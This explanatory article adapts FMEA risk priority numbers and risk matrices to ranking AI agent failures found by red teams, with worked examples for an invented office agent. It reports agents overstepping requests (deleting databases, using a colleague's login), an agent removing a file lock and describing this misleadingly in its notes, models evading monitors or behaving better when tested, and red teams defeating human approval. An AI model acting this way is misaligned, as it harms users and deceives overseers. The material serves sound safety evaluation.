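# Risk matrices and FMEA risk priority numbers for ranking AI agent failures

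## What are risk matrices, FMEA and risk priority numbers?

Risk matrices and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are safety engineering methods for ranking possible failures by importance. Some teams that test AI agents now use them because testing turns up more failures than a team can fix at once. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to edit files, send messages or run code. A red-team finding is a failure that testers caused on purpose and recorded, along with the conditions under which it occurred. After some weeks, a red team may have dozens of findings about one agent, including a few that are serious but rare and many that are frequent but minor.

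Makers of ordinary software also have to choose which defects to fix first. *Risk Priority Number* (Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson, 2014), a briefing from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two ways of choosing from 30 sample defect reports, ten from each of three users. The next release had room for about 3,000 lines of changed code. The five reports with the highest risk scores fitted into the release and made up roughly 40 percent of the total score, but they included only three of the users' nine most wanted repairs. Working down the users' own wish lists fitted six of those nine, which made up about 29 percent of the total score.

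### How an FMEA proceeds

FMEA is a procedure for listing failure modes, their causes and their effects, and rating each. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. Suppose an office agent e-mails a salary file to an outside address. The failure mode is sending the e-mail to the wrong recipient. The cause may be that two contacts have the same first name, and the effect is that a stranger reads the salaries.

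The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, set out the steps of the analysis. The analyst first defines what the system is for, what each part does and what counts as a failure, and draws block diagrams to show how the parts depend on one another. The analyst then lists the ways each part or function can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the item, on the next level up and on the whole system. Next, the analyst assigns each failure a severity category based on its worst possible consequence, and notes how an operator would discover the failure and could limit it. Last, the analyst proposes corrections, works out their side effects and documents the problems that no redesign could remove.

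The Department of Defense gave analysts a list of typical conditions to check so that they wouldn't overlook failure modes, including premature operation, intermittent operation, failure to stop at the prescribed time and degraded output. The wording suits pumps and relays, but it also fits AI agents fairly well. An agent that sends a draft before its user has approved it operates prematurely, and an agent that repeats a payment after the first one has gone through fails to stop. This standard expressly excludes software, so applying it to agents is an adaptation. The analyst also treats each failure as the only one in the system, unless nobody can detect it. In that case, the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do.

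Present-day practice keeps this order. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, describes the seven steps that the American and German car industries agreed on in 2019:

1. Plan the work and assemble a team from several disciplines.
2. Break the system into elements.
3. State the intended function of each element.
4. List the failure modes of each function, with their effects, their causes and the controls already in place.
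5. Rate the risk.
6. Take corrective action, then rate again.
7. Document the results and keep them up to date.

According to Reliamag, most analyses go wrong at the third step because a failure mode only makes sense relative to an intended function. A red team starts with observed failures and has to work back to the function each one violates before it can rate them.

### The three ratings and the risk priority number

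The rating step uses three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the consequence is if the failure happens. Occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is. Detection (D) is how likely the existing controls are to catch the failure before it reaches the customer, but its scale is reversed, so a high rating means the failure is hard to catch. Each number has an anchor, a short description of what it means. The anchors below, condensed from Reliamag, are typical of the car industry.

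| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safety hazard or breach of safety rules | More than 1 in 2 | No controls at all |
| 9 | Main function lost, with danger to people | 1 in 3 | Very remote chance |
| 8 | Main function lost | 1 in 8 | Remote chance |
| 7 | Main function degraded | 1 in 20 | Very low chance |
| 6 | Secondary function lost | 1 in 80 | Low chance |
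| 5 | Secondary function degraded | 1 in 400 | Moderate chance |
| 4 | Annoyance that most customers notice | 1 in 2,000 | Moderately high chance |
| 3 | Annoyance that some customers notice | 1 in 15,000 | High chance |
| 2 | Annoyance that sensitive customers notice | 1 in 150,000 | Very high chance |
| 1 | No discernible effect | Less than 1 in 1,500,000 | Almost certain |

Other tables define the same numbers differently, so a reader needs the table to interpret a rating such as 4. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, reprinted a widely used set that describes occurrence levels with phrases such as "few failures likely" instead of rates. The detection levels in that set depend on how early in the design process a proven test exists. For software defects, Hayes and colleagues used five detection levels, from an explicit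 alert to a fault that no user could notice in normal operation. They defined occurrence as the yearly number of encounters multiplied by the time needed to restore service.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings:

RPN = S × O × D

On ten-point scales, the risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000. According to Reliamag, the traditional advice is to act on any failure mode that scores above a fixed cut-off, commonly 100 or 125, or on the highest-scoring 10–20% of the list.

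Reliamag gives an example from bicycle assembly, where a worker can install a brake pad backwards. The brake then works badly, which puts the rider in danger (S = 9). The mistake happens about once in 2,000 assemblies (O = 4), and a test at the end of the line catches most cases (D = 4). The RPN is 9 × 4 × 4 = 144. The team adds a notch that makes the right orientation obvious, builds a fixture that blocks a reversed pad and improves the final test. Occurrence falls to 1 and detection to 2, so the new RPN is 9 × 1 × 2 = 18. Severity stays at 9 because a reversed pad that got through would be just as dangerous.

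With several failure modes, the products give a ranking. Franceschini and Galetto took four from a textbook analysis of a cooling fan:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor mounted at the wrong angle | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Fan vibrates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Motor burns out | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Motor misassembled to its housing | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

The misassembled motor has the highest severity of the four but the lowest RPN, because it is rare and fairly easy to spot. Some teams vary the formula. In their sample ranking, Hayes and colleagues replaced the product with a weighted sum that gave two severity scales a combined 60 percent of the weight, and detection and occurrence 20 percent each.

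### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories, with a priority level in each cell. It requires two judgements instead of the RPN's three, and the result is a word or a colour instead of a number. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, contains one of the best-known grids and defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap.

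The user first picks a severity category. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could permanently disable someone in part, put three or more people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal mishaps cost someone at least a day of work, or between $100,000 and $1 million, and negligible ones stay below that. The environmental criteria descend in the same way. The user then picks a probability level and reads off the cell:

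| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
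| Improbable (E): so unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A fault that could destroy $2 million of equipment and will probably do so at some point in the item's life gets the code 2C, and its risk level is Serious. Before the system exposes people to any known risk, an official with the right authority must accept that risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users must also formally concur. Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist, and warnings, training and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level.

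The Department of Defense prefers measured frequencies to verbal judgement where representative data exist, and it generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. For software, it adds a second grid that pairs severity with a "software control category" instead of probability. That category reflects how autonomously a software function acts, how much authority it has over the system and how much redundancy backs it up.

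### Where the methods came from

Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) dates FMEA to 1949 but notes that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor. Those who favour 1949 usually cite a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a manual from the Reliability Analysis Center, which was sponsored by the Department of Defense, credits NASA instead. NASA opened only in 1958, so if the military date is right, it adopted the method rather than inventing it. NASA's contractors were using versions of FMEA by the early 1960s, and NASA issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966.

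The engineering society now called SAE International issued its *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* in September 1967. MIL-STD-1629A is dated 24 November 1980, and its cover lists two predecessors, one for ships from 1974 and one from 1977. The Department of Defense withdrew the standard in August 1998.

The "C" in FMECA stands for criticality analysis, a second stage that ranks the failure modes from the first stage by severity and probability together. Where failure rates are available, as the Reliability Analysis Center explains, the analyst computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

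C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss, and t is the operating time. The manual's example is a transistor with 0.12345 failures per million hours, of which 9 percent are open circuits, or about 0.011 open circuits per million hours. If every open circuit ended the mission (β = 1) and the mission lasted 1,000 hours, C would be about 0.000011, or 11 lost missions in a million. When failure rates are not available, the analyst instead uses five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and plots them against severity to make a risk matrix.

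The RPN is associated mainly with the car industry. According to Barsalou, Ford and Toyota both used FMEA before 1977, the year Ford is often credited with introducing it to car making. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, published its first FMEA manual in 1993. In 2019 it and its German counterpart, the VDA, issued a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a lookup table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings. The RPN remains common outside car making.

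The military safety standard developed separately. The Department of Defense published the first edition, *MIL-STD-882*, in July 1969. By 1977, *MIL-STD-882A* had separate headings for hazard severity and hazard probability under risk assessment, and the 1984 edition added a grid of five probability levels by four severity categories. The current text is a 2023 revision of MIL-STD-882E, *Standard Practice System Safety*.

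### Four kinds of scale

The criticality number and the RPN are both products, but they multiply different kinds of numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms for this difference in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (*Science*, 1946). He classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they record, and used this to work out which calculations each scale permits.

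| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers record | Permitted arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Identity | Counting cases, finding the most common value |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Order | The above, plus comparing higher with lower and finding the median |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Order and equal steps | The above, plus comparing differences and taking averages |
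| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | Order, equal steps and a true zero | The above, plus multiplying and forming ratios |

A club can change its players' shirt numbers freely, as long as no two players share one. Finishing places in a race can also be renumbered, but the new numbers must keep the runners in order. The gaps between places have no fixed size. For example, the winner may be a second ahead of the runner-up, who may be ten minutes ahead of the third runner. Celsius degrees do have equal steps, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But the zero on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Weight has a true zero, so four kilograms is twice as heavy as two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

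Franceschini and Galetto point out that severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not by a fixed amount. Some of the quantities behind the ratings, such as the dollar limits in MIL-STD-882E or a failure rate of 1 in 400, are on ratio scales, and the criticality number multiplies quantities like these directly. The RPN multiplies the ratings instead, which many of its critics object to. Hayes and colleagues converted their six-point ratings before combining them, replacing the values 1 to 6 with 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 24, so that the top rating counted three times as much as the one below it.

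## How does a red team rate an agent failure for severity, occurrence and detection?

To rate agent failures, a red team has to turn its test records into three numbers. The records show what testers got the agent to do, while the ratings concern what it will do for ordinary users, and most of the work lies in getting from one to the other. The examples below come from five invented findings about one office agent, which handles files, e-mail and calendars on a company's shared systems:

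- F1: While clearing test data, the agent deletes a production database, the live one that the business depends on.
- F2: The agent reformats files that the user didn't ask it to touch.
- F3: The agent invites the wrong colleague to a meeting.
- F4: The agent overwrites a colleague's notes.
- F5: The agent makes a customer folder public to complete a sharing request.

### One failure mode, in one deployment, per task

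A red team can't rate a failure mode until it knows where the agent is used. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a failure mode as only one part of a risk, along with probability and consequences. They left the size of the harm out of their analysis because it depends so heavily on the deployment. For example, deleting a database does far more harm in a bank than in a training exercise.

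The frequency depends on the deployment too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the request. They made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six underlying models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers deleted only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios. A red team should therefore record the model, product, permissions and instructions with each finding, and rate the finding again if any of them changes.

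Rates also need a common denominator, so all five findings use the rate per task. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls per task, and one call in 5,000 fails in a particular way. About one task in 100 then contains the failure. On the occurrence scale used for the findings, the rate per call would score 3 and the rate per task would score 6.

The scores also depend on how the team divides failures into findings. F4 happens in one task out of 100 and has ratings of 3 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, so its RPN is 144. If the team instead split F4 into ten equally common findings, one for each type of document, each would happen in one task out of 1,000. Each finding's occurrence rating would drop to 4 and its RPN would be 3 × 4 × 8 = 96, which is below the customary cut-off of 100, even though the agent would overwrite just as many notes.

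Merging has the opposite effect. F1 has ratings of 9, 4 and 2, and F2 has ratings of 1, 8 and 9, so each has an RPN of 72. A tester might file both as "changes data outside the request". The merged entry takes the worse severity, 9, and F2's occurrence and detection ratings, 8 and 9, because F2 makes up nearly all the cases. Its RPN is 648, the score for a severe, frequent and hard-to-detect failure, although neither F1 nor F2 is all three.

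A sensible rule is to keep two observations in one entry only if they have the same mechanism and effect and the same control would catch both. The team should also settle the list before anyone calculates an RPN, because afterward it will be hard to resist splitting an awkward entry.

### Severity

Severity is the harm that follows if nobody catches the failure. A team can rate the worst credible effect or the typical one, but it should say which and apply the same choice to every finding. F3 usually leads to an apology and some lost time, which rates a 3. In a bad case, the meeting is about the wrongly invited colleague's dismissal. If the team rated that case a 7, the RPN would rise from 72 to 168.

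Under MIL-STD-1629A, raters score a failure by its worst effect, which makes it hard to overlook anything dangerous. But almost any agent failure has some severe possible outcome, so the ratings cluster at the top of the scale. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave illustrative ratings to twelve agent failures, assuming a typical high-stakes deployment, and rated every one critical or high. One of the twelve is an agent that deletes active files because their names contain "old", which somebody in an office with a working recycle bin might undo in ten minutes.

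"Credible" should exclude long chains of bad luck, but it has to include the deployment's known weaknesses. Qu and colleagues cite two incidents that resemble F1. In 2025 a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 a Cursor agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup, which was on the same storage volume. Before a team lowers F1's severity because backups exist, it should check whether the agent can delete those too.

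The five findings use the typical effect, expressed as the average loss from a case that nobody catches:

loss = $100 × 10^((S − 1)/2)

A severity of 1 stands for a $100 loss, and every two points multiply the loss by ten, so 3 stands for $1,000 and 9 for $1 million. The top rating, 10, stands for about $3.2 million, and any larger loss also gets a 10.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, and several published scales for agents use other criteria. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 based on how far the damage reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the four severity categories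 of MIL-STD-882E to an agent that helps with financial audits. A "catastrophic" failure compromises the integrity of the whole process, a "critical" failure produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings, and a "marginal" failure leaves the results degraded but usable.

A red team should rate severity separately from how badly the agent disobeyed. Anthropic rated the harm on one scale and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on another. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) likewise gave separate scores for how far an agent exceeded its mandate and how serious the consequences were. In one of their tests, an agent whose own login had failed switched to a colleague's account to submit the user's code for review. The agent had clearly exceeded its authority, but the damage was small.

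Detectability doesn't belong in severity either. Syed and colleagues based their ratings on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how easily someone could detect the failure beforehand. That works for a standalone rating, but an RPN would count detectability twice, once in severity and once in detection.

An AI model can rate the failures first when there are too many runs for people to read. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an AI judge reads the record of a run, lists every error, and gives each a score from 0 to 10 with an explanation. The researchers then convert the scores into low, medium and high. The record of a run rarely shows whether a backup exists or who could have opened a folder, so someone who knows the deployment still has to check the serious cases.

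### Occurrence

The occurrence rating starts from a count of k failures in n runs. The five findings use this scale:

rate per task = 10^(−(10 − O)/2)

An occurrence rating of 10 means that the failure happens in every task, 8 means one task in 10, and 2 means one in 10,000. The formula for converting a measured rate to a rating is O = 10 + 2 × log₁₀(rate), rounded to a whole number. The lowest rating, 1, covers rates of about one task in 32,000 and anything rarer.

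The count gives only an estimate of the rate, so the team should report a confidence interval with it. The Wilson interval is a common choice that also works for small counts. With p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Failures | Measured rate | 95% interval | Occurrence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 6 (from 4 to 7) |
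| 10 in 1,000 runs | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 6 (from 5 to 7) |
| 31 in 100 runs | 31% | 23% to 41% | 9 |

A hundred runs are enough to rate the occurrence of a common failure. A failure that appeared only once in those runs could have any of four occurrence ratings, so F4's RPN could range from 96 to 168. A failure that never appeared in n runs is harder to rate, because its true rate may still be above zero.

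The formula assumes independent runs. A hundred runs of a single prompt give a good estimate for that prompt but a poor one for the agent's work in general. Lim and Neo used 100 different coding sessions from 41 software projects. They took no more than four from any project, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from the largest one. They cut each session at a natural break and let an AI auditor continue it into one of three situations. Testing three models in all three situations made 900 tests. Depending on the model, the agent used a colleague's login in 1 to 6 percent of tests, in 6 to 31 percent it changed files when the user had only asked questions, and in 87 to 94 percent it got around a lock on a file.

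Those percentages apply to agents already in a tempting situation. An agent that breaks 9 locks out of 10 does so in very few tasks if it hardly ever meets a locked file. To get a rate for ordinary use, a team has to multiply two numbers:

rate per task = share of tasks with the triggering situation × failure rate in that situation

For F5, suppose the testers gave the agent 100 requests in which the normal way of sharing a folder failed, and the agent made the folder public in 20 of them. If the company's logs show that sharing fails this way in one task out of 2,000, the failure rate for F5 is 0.0005 × 0.2, or one task in 10,000, which gives an occurrence rating of 2. A team that used the 20 percent as the failure rate would get an occurrence rating of 9 and an RPN of 243 instead of 54.

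The second factor also needs care, because in some of Lim and Neo's login tests the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. Their 1 to 6 percent therefore understates how often an agent that finds such a login will use it. For a more accurate figure, the team should count only the runs in which the agent had the opportunity.

AI companies give similar warnings about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and notes that these rates don't represent average use. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra scored 0 percent on the same test. These results are useful for comparing models, but 48 percent would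 be a very misleading occurrence rate for an agent that mostly files documents.

Replaying ordinary work gives a better estimate of occurrence than testing with prompts chosen to be difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and compared them with the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92 percent of comparable cases, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

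OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, or about a third of a point on the occurrence scale used here. In the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator and pass this off as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. That error, a factor of 21, would move a rating by two or three points.

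Overall, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked about as well as the replays, because many of the rates barely changed. A team that has logs from an earlier version of its agent can therefore start with those. A team without logs can use public chatbot conversations. OpenAI tried this with the WildChat collection, and 95 percent of the predictions fell within roughly a factor of ten of the real rate. A factor of ten is two points on the scale, so the predictions are accurate enough to separate a common failure from a very rare one.

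Replays are harder with agents, because an untested model with access to live mailboxes and files could cause the harm the team is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. They tested the imitation by showing another model a real run and an imitated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

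Recognisable tests can also bias the rate downwards. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, and it labelled at least 98.9 percent of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failures will look rarer than they are, so a team can't assume that every red-team figure is an overestimate.

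Finally, occurrence should include attempts that a safeguard blocks. Of the four products that Qu and colleagues tested, OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three. A team that takes its occurrence rate from a product like this and then credits the same safeguard under detection counts the benefit twice.

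### Detection

In a factory, detection means catching a defect before it reaches the customer. That meaning is nearly useless for red-team findings, because the testers have already caught every failure on the list. The team still needs to know whether something will stop the failure in use, before it does harm. A failure that is easy to find in testing can be much harder to catch in use. For example, a tester finds F2 easily by comparing the files before and after the task, but no user does that on an ordinary working day.

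When a monitor catches a failure matters as much as whether it does. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. Half an hour is too late for F1, but it might be soon enough for F5 if no outsider has opened the folder. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra in outside use, and Transformer quotes the company's warning that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes. A late alarm can still limit the damage, for example by prompting someone to restore a file, but the team should count that benefit under severity.

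With this meaning settled, detection becomes a probability that the team can measure:

miss probability = D/10

A detection rating of 2 means that the controls miss 20 percent of failures, and a rating of 9 means that they miss 90 percent. The team measures this rate by planting failures of the relevant kind in otherwise normal work and counting how many go undetected.

In a large experiment of this type, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Human approval would get a detection rating of 9 and the automated check a 1.

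Most people apparently approve permission requests out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them, although they reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. In the experiment, testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The detection rating for human approval therefore gets worse the more often the agent asks. In addition, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

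Adding a second control may help less than a team expects. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only six commands that the automated check had let through. Together, the people and the automated check would have missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4 percent, compared with 11 percent for the automated check alone. If their misses had been independent, the combined miss rate would have been the product of their individual rates, or 9.5 percent.

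The testers were working on an artificial project, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings, though the gap is very large. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

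A miss probability applies only to the kind of failure that the team planted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* introduced the automated check as a remedy for this approval fatigue. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested the check on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, of which it missed 5.7 percent, and 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, of which it missed 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the 95 percent interval for the second figure runs from about 9 to 30 percent, which corresponds to detection ratings from 1 to 3. The check also has to let legitimate work through. Its first stage alone missed 1.8 percent of the synthetic thefts but wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The full version reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but missed more thefts. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same check independently on deliberately ambiguous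 tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the check didn't monitor file edits. For an office agent that mostly edits files, that gap would matter more than the average miss rate.

Some harm is visible only across a whole session. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that Microsoft's red team, over a year of attacking deployed agents, got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. The team sometimes wore people down with requests. It also led agents through small steps, none of which clearly called for review, although the combined result did. Catching this requires a control that looks at the full session, and most of the systems had none. F5 could happen the same way if the agent copies a folder, moves the copy to a shared drive and then widens access to the drive. To measure detection for such a failure, a red team has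 to plant the whole sequence. Microsoft advises breaking combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many systems.

The agent's own report is a weak control. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to edit a locked file and correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection. It removed the lock anyway, made its edit and carried on for another 60 messages without telling the user or restoring the lock. In its working notes, it described each step as a routine permission repair, so a user who skimmed them would have seen nothing wrong. A team that relies on agents to report their mistakes should plant some mistakes and count how many the agents report.

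Monitors can also produce many findings without helping to detect failures. Boston and colleagues planted errors in sets of documents and ran their audit agent 220 times. The monitors produced over 10,000 findings, but the runs with planted errors looked no different from the clean ones. The agent was at an early stage, and faults in how its parts fitted together hid everything else. The planted errors would get a detection rating close to 10. In their own risk rating, Boston and colleagues replaced detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long.

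*Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) suggests assuming poor detection for AI failures, with ratings of 6 to 10, because they are often silent. That seems a reasonable default for untested controls, although Anthropic's results show that a good automated check can do far better. Accidental failures may also be easier to catch than deliberately hidden ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. A test that planted only obvious errors would miss that weakness.

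Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, raises a more basic objection, questioning whether a hazard is any less severe just because someone can detect it. Detection doesn't change the severity, since deleting a production database does the same damage whenever the deletion goes through. But a control that stops eight out of ten attempts cuts the expected harm over many tasks to a fifth of what it would be without the control. Krisper notes that many methods leave out a separate control factor because analysts can represent it as a lower probability or a smaller impact.

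This answer holds only if detection means stopping the failure before harm. An alarm that sounds after an agent has deleted a database doesn't reduce the number of deletions. The benefit also ends if the control is removed. F1 has an RPN of 72 with a detection rating of 2, but if an administrator switches the check off, detection rises to 10 and the RPN to 360. A team should therefore name the control next to each low detection rating, so that anyone who removes a control knows which findings to rate again.

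### The scores of the five findings

The table gives the invented ratings for the office agent, with the quantity behind each in brackets.

| Finding | Severity (typical loss) | Occurrence (rate per task) | Detection (share missed) | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 9 ($1,000,000) | 4 (1 in 1,000) | 2 (20%) | 72 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 1 ($100) | 8 (1 in 10) | 9 (90%) | 72 |
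| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 3 ($1,000) | 4 (1 in 1,000) | 6 (60%) | 72 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 3 ($1,000) | 6 (1 in 100) | 8 (80%) | 144 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 9 ($1,000,000) | 2 (1 in 10,000) | 3 (30%) | 54 |

F4 has the highest RPN, at 144. F1, F2 and F3 tie for second at 72, and F5 is last at 54. Under the traditional cut-off of 100, the team would act only on F4, the overwritten notes.

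## Who scores AI agent failures this way, and what has it shown?

Published schemes for scoring AI agent failures almost always rate severity. Few measure how often failures happen or get past the controls, and none of the six compared here produces a full S × O × D score. The practice is also young. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, May 2025) listed failure modes, effects and criticality analysis among the engineering methods that were uncommon in AI or new to it.

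The six schemes rate different things. Boston et al. and Syed et al. sort failures into severity categories. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) scores single runs by an agent. AIVSS, from the software security foundation OWASP, scores security flaws in agents. OWASP published version 0.8 in March 2026. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) rates whole agents at a simulated financial firm, and *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates actions that an agent is about to take.

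| Scheme | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | How the ratings combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and colleagues | Four categories | Planned but not used | Replaced by exposure, which was not used | Severity alone |
| Syed and colleagues | Critical or high | None | One of four criteria for severity | Judgement |
| Tang and colleagues | Mild or severe | Chance that this action leads to harm | Partly counted in that chance | Lookup table, 0 to 3 |
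| OWASP | Part of a base score | None, though known attacks raise the score | Safeguards lower the score by up to a third | Base score plus an uplift, times a safeguard factor |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, 1 to 10 | None | Lack of human oversight, 1 to 5 | Weighted sum |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | Scores from 0 to 1 on several criteria | None by default | None by default | Weighted average |

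Leaving out occurrence can hide large differences between failures. The wrong invitation (F3) and the overwritten notes (F4) both have a severity of 3. But the office agent overwrites notes ten times as often, and the controls also miss that failure more often, so users experience about 13 uncaught cases of F4 for every one of F3.

### Sorting 10,453 findings by severity

Boston and colleagues ran the fullest test of the six. Their method defines risk as severity times probability times exposure, which is close to an RPN. In the experiment, however, they used only severity, explaining that the other two factors require information about a real deployment, which a synthetic test can't provide.

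The test data for their audit agent covered 120 fictional companies, each with ten documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, the researchers also made a second set of documents with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence, at one of four levels of difficulty. The agent processed all 120 clean sets and the 100 sets with errors, for a total of 220 runs.

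The agent had two known faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Because of these faults, the agent reported no errors in any run. The researchers wanted to know whether their monitors and severity categories would give useful results on a half-finished agent, and they think agents usually enter service in that state.

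| What the monitor found | Findings | Severity | Where the finding went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data that didn't match the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Other outliers within a run | 79 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Unusual processing times | 74 | Marginal | Automated tracking |
| Unusually incomplete extraction compared with other runs | 23 | Critical | A person |
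| Documents apparently missing | 220 | Critical | A person |

In total, 243 of the 10,453 findings went to people, which cut the number to review by a factor of 43. At one minute per finding, that would save about 170 hours. The rule is also repeatable and takes little effort to apply, since nobody has to classify findings one by one.

The cut is weak evidence that people saw the right findings. Each monitor came with a suggested severity, and every finding in the results has the severity suggested for its monitor. Nobody rated the harm from individual findings. In effect, the system sorted findings by which monitor raised them, and the researchers had made the important decisions when they set up the monitors.

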